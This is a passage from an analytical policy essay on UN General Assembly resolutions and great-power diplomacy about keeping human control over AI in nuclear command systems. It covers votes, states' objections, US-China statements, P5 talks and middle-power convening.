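| 1 | Demands human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI | What counts as control or oversight |
| 2 | Urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies and doctrines that affirm this control and put it into practice, and to inform relevant forums voluntarily | A deadline, and how much a state may withhold for national security |
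| 3 | Stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures | Which existing forum should develop them |
| 4 | Puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the session that opened in September 2026 | What the Assembly should do then |

"Demands" is about the strongest verb the Assembly can use, although the resolution is still a recommendation. Paragraph 1 also covers more than the Chinese and American statement, which applies to the decision to use nuclear weapons. It demands control over whole systems, which, read literally, include the warning sensors and the software that merges their data. But the resolution doesn't define oversight, so a government could say that an officer watching an automated system provides it.

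Paragraph 2 is more exact. Under it, the published policies should state that systems using AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". This rules out automated retaliation but permits software that recommends a strike to a person. The paragraph is less clear about whom it addresses, because "nuclear-weapon States" usually means the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea could therefore argue that it does not concern them. Paragraph 1 avoids this gap because it applies to nuclear command systems whoever owns them.

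The First Committee approved the draft on 31 October by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), nine states voted against it in the full Assembly. Six of them have nuclear weapons (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, North Korea and Israel), and the other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. Pakistan, India and China abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

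States also voted separately on two paragraphs. The sixth preambular paragraph, which describes how AI can fail, won only 94 votes in committee. Switzerland supported the resolution but abstained on that paragraph because the wording mixed general digital risks with those specific to AI and might overstate how directly an AI error could cause a nuclear incident. Eight states opposed the other paragraph, on returning to the subject in 2026, in the full Assembly. States did not vote separately on the demand for human control.

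### Objections and replies

Russia announced its opposition to the resolution the day before the committee vote. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate said that governments should not separate AI in nuclear command from the wider strategic balance, and that states with nuclear weapons should be the main participants in any discussion because the subject is so sensitive. The delegate also called the resolution premature because states have not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means, so any commitment would be open to conflicting readings.

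The point about definitions is fair, since paragraph 1 of the resolution is loosely worded, but it applies equally to the nuclear-armed states' own statements. All five nuclear-armed states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, including Russia, have affirmed human control in some form, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Paragraph 3 also calls for the shared understandings that Russia says are missing. The sponsors and Russia seem to agree that the terms must be defined but disagree about who should define them.

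In a joint explanation after the vote, France, the United Kingdom and the United States said they could not support the text because it "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI (France, *Explanation of vote*, 2025). That description of the text is correct, since the only benefits it mentions concern disarmament, and it leaves out the possible gains in warning, safety and communications that military planners care about.

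The complaint that the text was one-sided is a less convincing reason for voting no, because governments that shared it also voted yes or abstained. Australia and Switzerland voted yes, although both wanted more in the text about AI's potential to reduce nuclear risk. Japan abstained, citing the need to balance risks and opportunities. India also abstained, and its delegate said that people would take any decision to use nuclear weapons, that AI might improve nuclear command and that states should not stigmatise a whole technology, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). The states that voted no must therefore have differed from these governments on something other than balance.

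RSIS analysts suggest that one reason was that nuclear-armed states wanted to guard against the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create. The separate vote on the 2026 agenda is consistent with this explanation, because a government that objected only to the lack of language about benefits would have less reason to oppose another discussion, where it could ask for that language.

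RSIS also reports that China abstained for reasons similar to those of the other nuclear-armed states. It says Pakistan argued that the text failed to cover risks outside nuclear command or account for how much nuclear-armed states differ in how they run their command systems and what they disclose about them. The first criticism has some merit, given the danger from AI-assisted surveillance of nuclear forces. The second is relevant to paragraph 2, because publishing doctrine is less risky for a state with a large, survivable arsenal than for one that relies on secrecy to protect a small one.

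Sponsors had little opportunity to answer the objections, because the Assembly's rules bar them from explaining their votes on their own proposals. Mexico's reply is in its statement introducing the draft, which came before most of the objections. Its delegate said that the text had grown out of proposals from other delegations over several months, and stressed that it created no new mechanism and would cost the UN nothing. That partly answers the charge that the resolution prejudges a complex discussion, because it starts no negotiation.

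Some of the sharpest replies came from states that supported the text but did not sponsor it. Egypt's delegate regretted that Mexico had made the text much less ambitious on disarmament to seek agreement, only for the nuclear-armed states to reject it. Egypt and Zimbabwe both objected to the title's reference to "possible" risks, because they consider the risks real. Zimbabwe (2025) called in its written statement for "total and uncompromised human control". Both governments still voted yes, though Mexico's compromises had made them less enthusiastic.

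### The Dutch and South Korean resolutions

The Netherlands and South Korea had brought military AI to the Assembly a year before Mexico's text. Their resolution, 79/239 of 24 December 2024, encouraged voluntary help for developing countries and asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to collect governments' views on matters other than autonomous weapons. The United Nations said his report would summarize those views and catalogue existing and emerging proposals for norms. The United States voted for the resolution.

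Guterres published the report in June 2025. In September South Korea held the presidency of the Security Council, which rotates monthly, and convened an open debate on AI and international security. Guterres told the meeting that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Australia's foreign minister argued there that human judgement and conscience should constrain any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Council can bind states in ways the Assembly cannot, but its five permanent members, all nuclear-armed, can each veto its resolutions. The debate let South Korea raise the matter there without asking them to agree to anything.

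The Dutch and South Korean follow-up, resolution 80/58, passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, on the same day as Mexico's. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. The Assembly urged states to address the "opportunities and challenges" of military AI and arranged three days of informal exchanges in Geneva on the Secretary-General's report.

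The United States had changed sides. Its delegation said in its *Explanation of vote* that the Trump administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It feared that the resolution would be a first step towards a global regime with authority over American forces, though it welcomed talks with other countries outside the UN. This response is much harsher than the three allies' rejection of Mexico's text, which was a single sentence about benefits, even though 80/58 asks for less.

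The American votes therefore reflect Washington's view of the UN more than the content of either text. Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, record that in the same session the United States forced votes on several resolutions previously adopted by consensus and opposed others it had once supported. A more balanced Mexican draft might have won Japan's support, but probably not this administration's.

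### Three days in Geneva

The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes them as the first meeting under UN auspices on military AI as a whole. The United States stayed away, but experts discussed the Maven Smart System, which American forces had used to help identify targets in Iran earlier that year.

Many participants warned that faster decisions leave less time for human judgement and raise the risk of unintended escalation. Their proposals included a binding ban on AI in targeting, a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill, and exchanges of information. Russia's delegate firmly opposed anything binding. The participants broadly agreed on only one point, that more consultations would be useful.

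Nuclear command took up a small part of the meeting, which Klare describes as mostly about conventional operations. Some speakers warned about AI in nuclear command systems, and many repeated that people must make decisions on nuclear use. Mexico's resolution had not created a meeting of its own, so this was one of the few places where governments could discuss its subject that year.

The United States has taken part in REAIM without Russia, and the reverse was true in Geneva, so neither forum has brought the two largest nuclear powers into the same discussion of military AI.

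Both subjects were due back before the First Committee in autumn 2026. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) had to give the committee a factual summary of the Geneva exchanges. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, had asked states to use the months before the session to think about next steps. Paragraph 4 of Mexico's resolution had put the nuclear item on the agenda.

Countries that commented on Mexico's first text wanted different changes, so any successor would face competing demands. Switzerland wanted a fuller account of what human control means for nuclear weapons and more concrete plans for follow-up. Japan and India wanted more about benefits, and Egypt wanted more about disarmament. A meeting or expert group would satisfy part of the Swiss request, but it would need money. Mexico had recommended its first text partly on the ground that it cost nothing, when the UN's cash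 shortage was making delegations wary of expensive proposals.

### Why allies supported one text and not the other

The United States opposed both resolutions of December 2025. No other NATO member opposed or abstained on 80/58, but many states under nuclear protection abstained on 80/23. Full Assembly votes on some other texts from the same session help to explain the difference.

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained |
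|---|---|---|---|
| Expert group on verifying nuclear disarmament | 170 | 2 | 2 |
| Military AI (80/58) | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| Humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons | 135 | 11 | 33 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 119 | 45 | 12 |
| AI in nuclear command (80/23) | 118 | 9 | 44 |

Loyalty to Washington and the nuclear subject can each be at most part of the explanation. The text on the verification group was also about nuclear weapons, and 167 states supported it in committee, a total that must include most American allies. Only the United States and Russia voted against it. Allies will apparently support a UN text on nuclear matters against American wishes if it sets up technical work and if France and the United Kingdom do not oppose it.

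Mexico's text met neither condition. It contained a demand about how nuclear forces operate, presented as a disarmament measure. The phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" or a close equivalent appears in three of the four operative paragraphs. Most allies accept elimination as a distant goal but for now rely on the forces that the resolution covers. An ally that voted for Mexico's text also had to vote differently from France and the United Kingdom as well as the United States, whereas France and the United Kingdom neither opposed 80/58 nor abstained on it.

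It probably also mattered who wrote the two texts. The Netherlands and South Korea both rely on American nuclear protection and know what a government in that position can accept. They asked for a report and then for a meeting, so an ally could vote yes without taking a view on anyone's weapons. Mexico has no such protector to consider, so it could raise the nuclear question directly, but allies then had to decide how far to follow a country that does not share their constraints.

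The table also shows that Mexico's resolution met less opposition than the usual split in the Assembly would suggest. It had almost the same number of supporters as the resolution on the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but only nine opponents compared with forty-five. Japan, for instance, voted against the treaty resolution but abstained on Mexico's. Allies evidently find a demand for human control easier to tolerate than a ban, even when they will not vote for it.

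The comparison with Austria's humanitarian resolution is less favorable to the sponsors. UN General Assembly records show that Japan and India voted for Austria's resolution but abstained on Mexico's. They accept the sponsors' starting premise that nuclear war would be a catastrophe for everyone, but not that this settles what the Assembly should say about nuclear command. Pakistan abstained on both resolutions and objected to debates that treat nuclear weapons as a purely humanitarian matter and leave out the security concerns of states that rely on them.

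### A majority without nuclear weapons

None of the 118 states that voted for resolution 80/23 operates a nuclear command system, so none can carry out the resolution's main demand. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, calls the resolution a cautious step towards lower risk, limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons. RSIS is more hopeful, and values the resolution as a point of reference and the start of a regular discussion in which norms and confidence-building measures could develop.

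Statements by governments that did not support the resolution already provide some evidence for the hopeful reading. France, the United Kingdom and the United States repeated in their joint explanation their commitment to human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The sponsors had credited only France and the United Kingdom with this wording. The Trump administration therefore endorsed the broader version a year after its predecessor had agreed on the narrower one with China. India also stated its position publicly.

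These statements are modest gains because they repeat existing policy and nobody can check them. But they are close to what paragraph 2 asks for, and other governments can quote them back. Australia gave a similar reason for voting yes. Its delegate thought the resolution would show nuclear-armed states that others expect human control and openness about doctrine, but added that those states are responsible for managing the risks and must take part in any future discussion.

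A majority can therefore ask questions that nuclear-armed states feel some pressure to answer, but it has much less power over what happens next. Russia's delegate, for example, spoke against the verification group and said that Russia would not take part, that the group's work would have no authority for Moscow, and that negotiators in any future disarmament talks would have to start from scratch.

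## The view that nuclear-armed states must agree first

Russia's dismissal of the verification group is an extreme case of a more widely held view that talks about nuclear forces achieve little unless nuclear-armed states take part from the start. Only those states know in detail how their command systems use AI and can change those systems. When other governments write a rule, they are guessing about equipment they have never seen and relying on the states that rejected the rule to carry it out.

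The need for secrecy strengthens the case for nuclear-armed states agreeing first. Experts from the P5 states met online in June 2024 to discuss AI in nuclear command. The organisers' summary, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024), lists reasons why the five governments were wary of the subject: confidentiality, competition, a belief that the technology was not mature enough, and even denial that there was any risk. Confidentiality and competition become greater obstacles in front of an audience. A government can't talk usefully about false warnings without admitting something about where its own system could fail. It might do so to one rival in return for a similar admission, but is unlikely to do so in front of the whole General Assembly. The experts thought that not knowing what others were building was already adding to tension. The remedy was to publish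 more, but governments had little incentive to do that while relations were so bad.

A premature vote may also do harm. A government that publicly votes no has to give reasons, and its diplomats may then feel bound to defend them at later meetings. There is little evidence of this so far. The United States voted against Mexico's resolution in 2025 but restated its commitment to human control when it did, and within a year it was discussing the military use of AI with China. Russia's refusal to join the verification group fits the argument better, but Russia might have refused even without a vote.

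### Support for P5 talks and opposition to any rules

People who say the nuclear-armed states should agree first can have opposite aims. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association in Washington, wants rules and thinks this is the way to get them. In the association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), he calls for the major nuclear-armed states to make a formal, ideally binding, commitment to keep effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Technical talks could accompany this commitment. Kimball considers the "human in the loop" principle necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on definitions or on any way to hold each other to account.

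The Trump administration objects in principle to international rules on AI. In 2025, it told the UN that it would reject any attempt to control the technology. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

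These two positions can be hard to tell apart in a debate, because both lead a government to say that it is the wrong forum and too early. Asking what the speaker would do instead helps to distinguish them. Kimball proposes a specific pledge and names the states that should make it. The Trump administration offers bilateral talks with China, so it doesn't oppose every form of restraint, but it offers nothing a third country could join. Russia is harder to place, because Kimball might accept its argument at the UN that nuclear-armed states should be at the centre of any discussion, but not its view that commitments were premature.

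A government that wants private talks among nuclear-armed states may welcome a middle power as a discreet host, but one that opposes international rules altogether won't change its mind because of a better venue.

### National policies and the Lima statement

Three of the five have written policies on human control. In its 2022 AI strategy, the British defence ministry promised to keep "human political control" of the country's nuclear weapons at all times, regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems. In its Nuclear Posture Review of the same year, the Pentagon promised to keep a person in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. France joined Britain and the United States that year in the shared sentence that later appeared in REAIM's Seoul text.

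The British promise is the narrowest of these, since a prime minister could keep political control even if software prepared everything the prime minister read. The shared sentence also covers the people who assess a warning. But all of these are declarations of a government's own policy, which a later government can change without breaking an agreement.

When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They did not sign a joint document, but each government published its own account of the meeting. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) both include those words. Matching accounts are weaker than a signed text, but they make it hard for either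 side to say later that the other misunderstood.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). The commitment is still modest, because the leaders affirmed a need without promising to do anything, and they spoke only of the decision itself. The sentence doesn't mention AI, although both governments placed it among their remarks on AI. One advantage of this omission is that the sentence would also rule out an older kind of automatic launch system that used no machine learning. In the next sentence, the leaders called for a prudent and responsible approach to military AI in general.

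According to both accounts, the two governments laid the groundwork by holding talks on AI and co-sponsoring each other's General Assembly resolutions on it. Neither resolution dealt with weapons, but the most important agreement so far between two nuclear-armed rivals on military AI and nuclear risk grew partly out of UN diplomacy. This counts against the view that wider talks must wait until the nuclear-armed states agree.

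VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024) noted that it was unclear whether more talks would follow. Biden left office two months later.

### The American and Chinese contacts of 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI when Trump visited China in May 2026. A Chinese spokesman said afterwards that they had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

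Xi's visit to Washington in September produced more definite agreements. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet announcing a channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), for the Associated Press, reports that China's Foreign Ministry confirmed both the channel and the dialogue.

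Separately, the Chinese and U.S. militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). The memorandum may matter more for nuclear risk than the AI channel. If an autonomous drone strayed towards a radar or a missile base, officers on both sides would need to speak within minutes, and it is unclear whether a channel for AI incidents would connect them. Neither government has published a definition of an incident.

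The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he described the agreement in more than one way during the interview. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

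The first rule would require a person to take part every time software chose a target, while the second would require a person only to take part in starting a large operation, and software could run much of what followed. Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons, but both versions would cover their use, which would count as a major operation under any reading. Still, being "involved" is a weaker standard than the "control" that the two governments affirmed in Lima.

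China's written account also differs. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against the security risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's proposal about AI in general, not as an agreement between the two leaders. In the same account, Trump listed super intelligence with farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found that no written statement from the talks included the agreement Bessent described. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said the two sides needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

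| Meeting | In writing | Said by officials |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Both governments affirm the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and for prudence with military AI | Sullivan: the two countries had never made this statement before |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI, a channel for AI incidents, and a plan to sign a memorandum on military crisis communication | – |
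| Shenzhen, November 2026 | China's account: Xi called for AI to remain under human control | Bessent: the leaders agreed on human involvement in military decisions; Trump: some "joint guardrails" are needed |

The older Lima statement is therefore still stronger in its wording on nuclear weapons. The 2026 contacts added channels for talks, which Lima lacked. They may also have extended the subject to conventional operations, if Bessent's description is accurate and China shares it. Neither side has explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

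Specialists disagree about how much to expect from the US-China dialogue. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a proposal by Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, to seek agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's. The analyst Paul Triolo hopes instead for a crisis mechanism with red lines, including some on autonomous military escalation. The Brookings essay considers even Triolo's idea too ambitious for the next phase. Its lower expectations seem right for now, because the two governments still describe the same agreement differently.

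### The P5 process

The P5 also have their own forum, the P5 process, in which they have consulted each other since 2009 under a rotating chair. Its best-known product is a joint statement of January 2022 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Russia invaded Ukraine the following month and soon made nuclear threats. The five can therefore agree on a principle, but such an agreement may do little to restrain them.

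The experts who met in June 2024 reported that the five nuclear-weapon states had been unable to agree even on a high-level declaration that people would remain responsible for decisions on nuclear use. The experts still thought such a declaration "ought to be achievable", because each of the five had already said something similar, alone or with allies.

The obstacle seems to be that governments want to discuss other issues at the same time. The experts thought a declaration was possible if the five kept the subject separate from their other disputes. But many of the same experts said that nobody could discuss AI in nuclear command apart from cyber and space security, and Russia later made a similar argument at the UN. A state that fears American satellites and precision weapons may be unwilling to agree with Washington on human control, even though the principle requires almost nothing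 of either government, while the talks exclude the threat to its own forces.

Kimball wrote in September 2026 that the five nuclear-weapon states had held no sustained discussions on how each would put human control into practice. By his account, any mention of AI in the P5's consultations earlier that year had not led to such discussions. In 2024, the experts had called the P5 process the obvious place for them. They added that the governments would have to send the right people, since a general disarmament diplomat may know little about warning software and an engineer may have no authority to discuss it.

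### Unofficial dialogue in Geneva and Stockholm

Even if the nuclear-armed states have to agree first, other countries can provide money, a meeting place and a chair whom all sides trust. They have so far done most of this work through research institutes.

The Geneva Centre for Security Policy and the Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, have run their series for non-government experts from the P5 since 2021. At a roundtable in Geneva in December 2023, one session covered AI in nuclear command. It went well enough that the organisers devoted the next year's work to the subject, and the online meeting of June 2024 followed. The organisers wrote the summary and described it as their best effort, not a consensus. It does not attribute opinions to any person or country. This protects a Chinese or Russian expert who says something that would be unwelcome at home, but it also means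 that outsiders cannot tell which countries' experts thought a joint declaration was possible.

SIPRI's two-day workshop in Stockholm included diplomats as well as specialists in nuclear weapons, military AI and arms control. The researchers asked whether military AI creates new risks of escalation or makes existing ones worse, rather than what the P5 could declare. Participants explored the question through three scenarios. Officials can use a scenario to discuss how a government might misread a drone attack without revealing how their own warning systems work. Participants came from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states. SIPRI did not name the seven, but at least two must have been outside the P5.

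American foundations paid for much of this. The Future of Life Institute and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation supported the Geneva work, and the Carnegie Corporation of New York funded the Stockholm workshop. Switzerland and Sweden provided the settings. A middle power that wanted a larger supporting role could start by funding meetings beyond the life of a single grant, so that the same people keep returning. It could also issue visas quickly, lend an experienced diplomat as chair, and brief governments that did not attend on the results. None of this requires anyone to endorse a text, and the host can include Russians, whom the REAIM hosts have not invited.

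It is very hard to know whether such meetings change anything. The timing in 2024 suggests that they might. Experts from the five states discussed a declaration on human responsibility in June, and the leaders of two of those states affirmed something close to it in November. But both governments traced the Lima statement to official talks and UN resolutions. Neither mentioned the roundtables, though an official who used an idea from one would have good reason not to mention it. Human responsibility was also a familiar idea by then, since France, the United Kingdom and the United States had published their version two years earlier. The organisers in Geneva and Stockholm do not claim to have changed any government's policy. They can show that the meetings took place, roughly who was represented and what the organisers wrote afterwards.

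### The Manchester Compact

The United Kingdom is trying to bring a larger group together. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The plan covers human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

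The G20's most promising feature is its membership. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states belong to it: China, France, India, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. So do South Korea, Japan, Mexico, Canada and Australia. Neither REAIM nor the Geneva exchanges of 2026 included both the United States and Russia, but a G20 summit could. It would also bring Mexico, which wrote the UN resolution, together with three of the states that voted against it.

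But the G20 works by consensus and deals mainly with economic matters, and Britain has not announced nuclear command as a subject. A general sentence on human control might win Chinese support, since it would be close to what Xi said in Shenzhen. The Trump administration's dislike of global rules is a more obvious obstacle. Adding military uses to the agenda would give Russia and the United States another reason to refuse, but without them the compact may do little about nuclear risk.

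Britain's own position complicates this. Cole and Wilkinson (2026) write in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that Britain is investing heavily in military AI and relies on American technology to do so. In September Burnham announced a partnership with Washington on AI and autonomy, meant partly to help the two armed forces work together. Some British policymakers already worry that an unreliable ally could switch off systems Britain depends on. Unlike middle powers under another state's protection, Britain can speak from experience about running a nuclear force. But it voted against the UN text on human control, so supporters of that text may ask why they should accept a British one.

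### Whether rivals get a veto

If everyone else has to wait for the nuclear-armed states to agree, any one of those states can stop progress by refusing to talk, possibly for reasons unrelated to AI. In July 2024, for example, China's Foreign Ministry announced that China had suspended arms control talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Delay also makes restrictions harder to secure, because it is harder to persuade armed forces to remove a tool they have installed than to persuade them not to buy it. Kimball describes the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces as racing to bring AI into their command systems.

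Supporters of talks among nuclear-armed states can reasonably reply that not all of these states need to agree at once. France, the United Kingdom and the United States issued their statement on human control of nuclear weapons without Russia or China, and Biden and Xi issued theirs without Russia. A government can also review its own command system without any partner, and it has a selfish reason to keep unreliable software away from its missile warnings. But where restraint has to be mutual, a rival can still block an agreement. A state that believes a tool gives it an advantage will want its rival to give up something similar, and no resolution or summit text can make the rival agree.

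That reply supports starting small, but it does not show that other states must wait. The UN resolutions on AI helped prepare the Lima statement, and Mexico then quoted the statement in its own resolution, asking those who had made it to go further. Wider diplomacy did not obstruct narrower talks in either case. The experts at the June 2024 meeting did not insist on a strict sequence either. They regarded AI in nuclear command as primarily a matter for the nuclear-weapon states, but thought that other countries should join discussions about reducing the risks, in small or regional groups if larger forums would not work.

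## Whether an ally under nuclear protection can convene

All three governments that have hosted a REAIM summit rely on American nuclear protection, while Mexico and Austria, which have pressed hardest on AI in nuclear command, are not under any country's nuclear protection. If this is more than a coincidence, middle powers would find it hard to lead on the subject, because the governments with the best access to Washington would be the least able to raise it, and those free to raise it would have little influence on the people who control nuclear weapons.

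### What an alliance does to a host

Every NATO member except France takes part in the Nuclear Planning Group, where ministers discuss the alliance's nuclear policy. Dutch, Belgian, German and Italian pilots also train to drop American nuclear bombs, which analysts believe the United States keeps at bases in those countries. South Korea and the United States have had a consultative group on nuclear matters since 2023. Officials in these groups probably know more about nuclear planning than their Mexican or Austrian counterparts, but they can't use what they know in an open meeting. The Dutch government, for example, does not confirm that there are bombs in the Netherlands.

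Joint equipment is another constraint. Canada helps run NORAD, and Australia hosts a ground station at Pine Gap that relays data from American missile-warning satellites. A rule about AI in warning systems could apply to some of this equipment, so neither government could promise much without asking the United States first.

Allies also have to consider how adversaries would interpret their diplomacy. A public quarrel over how American weapons should operate might make the American promise to defend them look weaker to Russia, China or North Korea. Small differences in wording can also affect whether an ally joins a statement. In April 2013 Japan refused to join about 80 states in declaring that nuclear weapons must never be used again "under any circumstances", since those circumstances would include the defence of Japan. Six months later it joined a similar statement that still contained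 the phrase, after the drafters had changed other passages.

Sometimes the protector pressures its allies directly. In October 2016, before a UN vote on whether to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons, the United States sent its NATO allies a paper in which it urged them to vote no rather than abstain, and asked them to stay away from any negotiations that followed. Nearly all of them voted no, but the Netherlands abstained and later attended the negotiations.

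In return, an ally's diplomats can find out which wording Washington would refuse before anyone circulates a draft. South Korea may have benefited from this access when it put the American, British and French sentence on human control into REAIM's Seoul text. But such access helps only while the protector wants to take part, and the United States declined to endorse the A Coruña text.

### How allies voted on Mexico's resolution

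The vote on resolution 80/23 is the clearest test so far of what allies will support on AI in nuclear command. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) records each state's vote in committee on 31 October 2025. The table groups these votes by the state's relation to nuclear weapons.

| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed states | 0 | 6 | 3 |
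| NATO members without nuclear weapons | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Australia, Japan and South Korea | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Belarus, under Russian protection | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All other states | 114 | 2 | 9 |

All 29 NATO members without nuclear weapons abstained, including Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. So did Japan and South Korea. Australia was the only state under nuclear protection to vote yes. No protected state voted no, and none was among the nine states that the United Nations lists as voting no in the full Assembly a month later.

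A uniform abstention by allies is a refusal to follow their protector, even if it looks timid. In 2016 the United States told its allies that abstaining was not good enough, yet in 2025 none of them joined it, France and the United Kingdom in voting no. Belarus likewise did not follow Russia, whose delegate had urged other governments to vote against the text.

A military alliance did not by itself stop a state from supporting Mexico. The Philippines and Thailand are treaty allies of the United States, and both voted yes. Kazakhstan belongs to a Russian-led alliance and co-sponsored the resolution. All three have joined the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, so their defence policies do not formally depend on an ally's nuclear forces. New Zealand, which also voted yes, has kept nuclear weapons out of its ports since the 1980s, and the United States suspended its defence commitment in response.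 The abstainers in NATO and East Asia, by contrast, all rely on nuclear weapons for their defence.

Separate votes on two paragraphs show differences among the protected states that the final result does not. Belgium, Canada and Japan voted to put the subject back on the Assembly's agenda in 2026, although they abstained on the resolution as a whole. Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and South Korea abstained on both the agenda paragraph and the whole resolution. South Korea was also the only protected state to oppose the paragraph on how AI can malfunction or mislead. This is surprising because South Korea hosted the Seoul summit, whose own text warned of the risks of military AI. When its delegate spoke on the session's nuclear resolutions, he discussed a different text and did not explain the vote.

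That other text came from the New Agenda Coalition, a group of six states, including Mexico, that presses for faster nuclear disarmament. According to UN Transcripts, the South Korean delegate complained that one paragraph of the text "in effect creates a third category" of parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty recognises only states with nuclear weapons and states without them, so the third category is presumably states that have none but rely on an ally's. The table counts 32 non-nuclear American allies in NATO and the Pacific, and 28 of them, including Australia, voted against that paragraph. Allies evidently find it easier to accept a demand about how their protector runs its nuclear forces than one aimed at their own position.

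### Why Australia voted yes

Unlike the abstaining allies, Australia explained its vote beforehand. According to UN Transcripts, its delegate described the resolution as a signal about "human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons". That is narrower than the text, which demands human control over entire command systems. The delegate also welcomed the resolution's support for commitments that China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already made. On this reading, Australia was asking its protector, the United States, to keep a promise, and could vote yes without seeking a change in American policy.

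Other allies could have made the same argument. Japan's delegate praised Mexico for consulting governments that disagreed with it and for revising the draft, and said Japan wanted to keep discussing the subject with Mexico. Japan still abstained because the text left out the benefits of AI, a complaint Australia shared.

Geography and institutions may explain some of the difference. Australia does not belong to NATO's planning group, has no American bombs on its territory and is far from North Korea and Russia. Yet it hosts part of the American warning network, so an ally that shares such equipment can still vote yes. Australia is only one case, and its Labor government is more sympathetic to disarmament than its conservative predecessors. Still, its vote shows that an ally can openly support such a text and give reasons its protector would find hard to reject.

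### From Oslo to the ban treaty

Starting a process is harder than voting for another country's text, but Norway, a founding member of NATO, did so in March 2013. It invited governments to Oslo to discuss what a nuclear explosion would do to people and whether anyone could help the survivors. It asked for scientific evidence and did not propose a treaty. Delegates from 127 states came and heard that no government or aid organisation could cope with the immediate emergency.

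The P5 all stayed away from Norway's meeting, saying it would distract from practical steps towards disarmament, even though three of them were Norway's allies. India and Pakistan attended, and India's delegate told the UN in 2025 that his country had attended all four conferences in the series, including one that Austria held in 2022.

Mexico hosted the second conference, in Nayarit in February 2014. The Mexican chair concluded that the discussions should lead to a legally binding instrument and called the meeting a point of no return. Austria hosted the third, in Vienna that December, and 158 states attended. The United States and the United Kingdom came, although the host was neutral and the campaign for a ban was already growing. They may have decided that staying away would no longer slow the process. At the end of the conference, Austria issued a pledge to "fill the legal gap" on nuclear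 weapons, which more than 120 governments later supported.

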